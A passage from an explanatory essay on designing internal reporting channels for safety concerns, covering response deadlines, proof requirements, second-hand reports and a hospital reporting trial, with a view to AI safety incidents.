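| 1 day, 50% correct | 39 | 48 |

A quick response and a careful one are about equally useful for the urgent problem, but for the distant problem the quick response is worth little more than half as much. A single response-time target for all reports will therefore do the most harm in slow, difficult cases, where an investigator has time to get the answer right.

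In AI safety, requiring detailed proof to keep out weak reports would do more harm than good, because an engineer who sees an odd log has no proof yet and may need the channel's help to get it. IZA World of Labor notes that requiring such proof or refusing anonymous reports should deter false claims, but also makes honest reporting more burdensome.

Refusing second-hand accounts would be a mistake too. According to Welch, managers in the NAVEX data were 47.7% more likely to substantiate second-hand reports than first-hand ones. Compliance officers told him that people who report something they only heard about have usually checked it first. A colleague who passes on a worrying chat message may therefore have already done some of the triage.

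In the Australian trial, staff in the units with the new package reported more problems, and a broader mix of them. Reports of patients' falls doubled, but their share of all reports dropped from 36% to 24% because staff also reported more problems with documentation, clinical care and aggression. Most of the managers who handled the extra reports got no additional time or money, and the trial didn't measure whether the problems were fixed. A hospital that copied the package without hiring anyone might have learned about more problems than it could fix.

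To avoid rushed investigations, a company can set separate time limits for separate decisions. It might require someone to take responsibility for an urgent report within 30 minutes and decide within an hour whether to pause the work, but set no fixed deadline for finding the cause. While the work is paused, the investigator can take three weeks without putting anyone at risk from it. She will still face pressure to finish because every day of the pause costs money, so someone who isn't responsible for the schedule should decide whether to restart.
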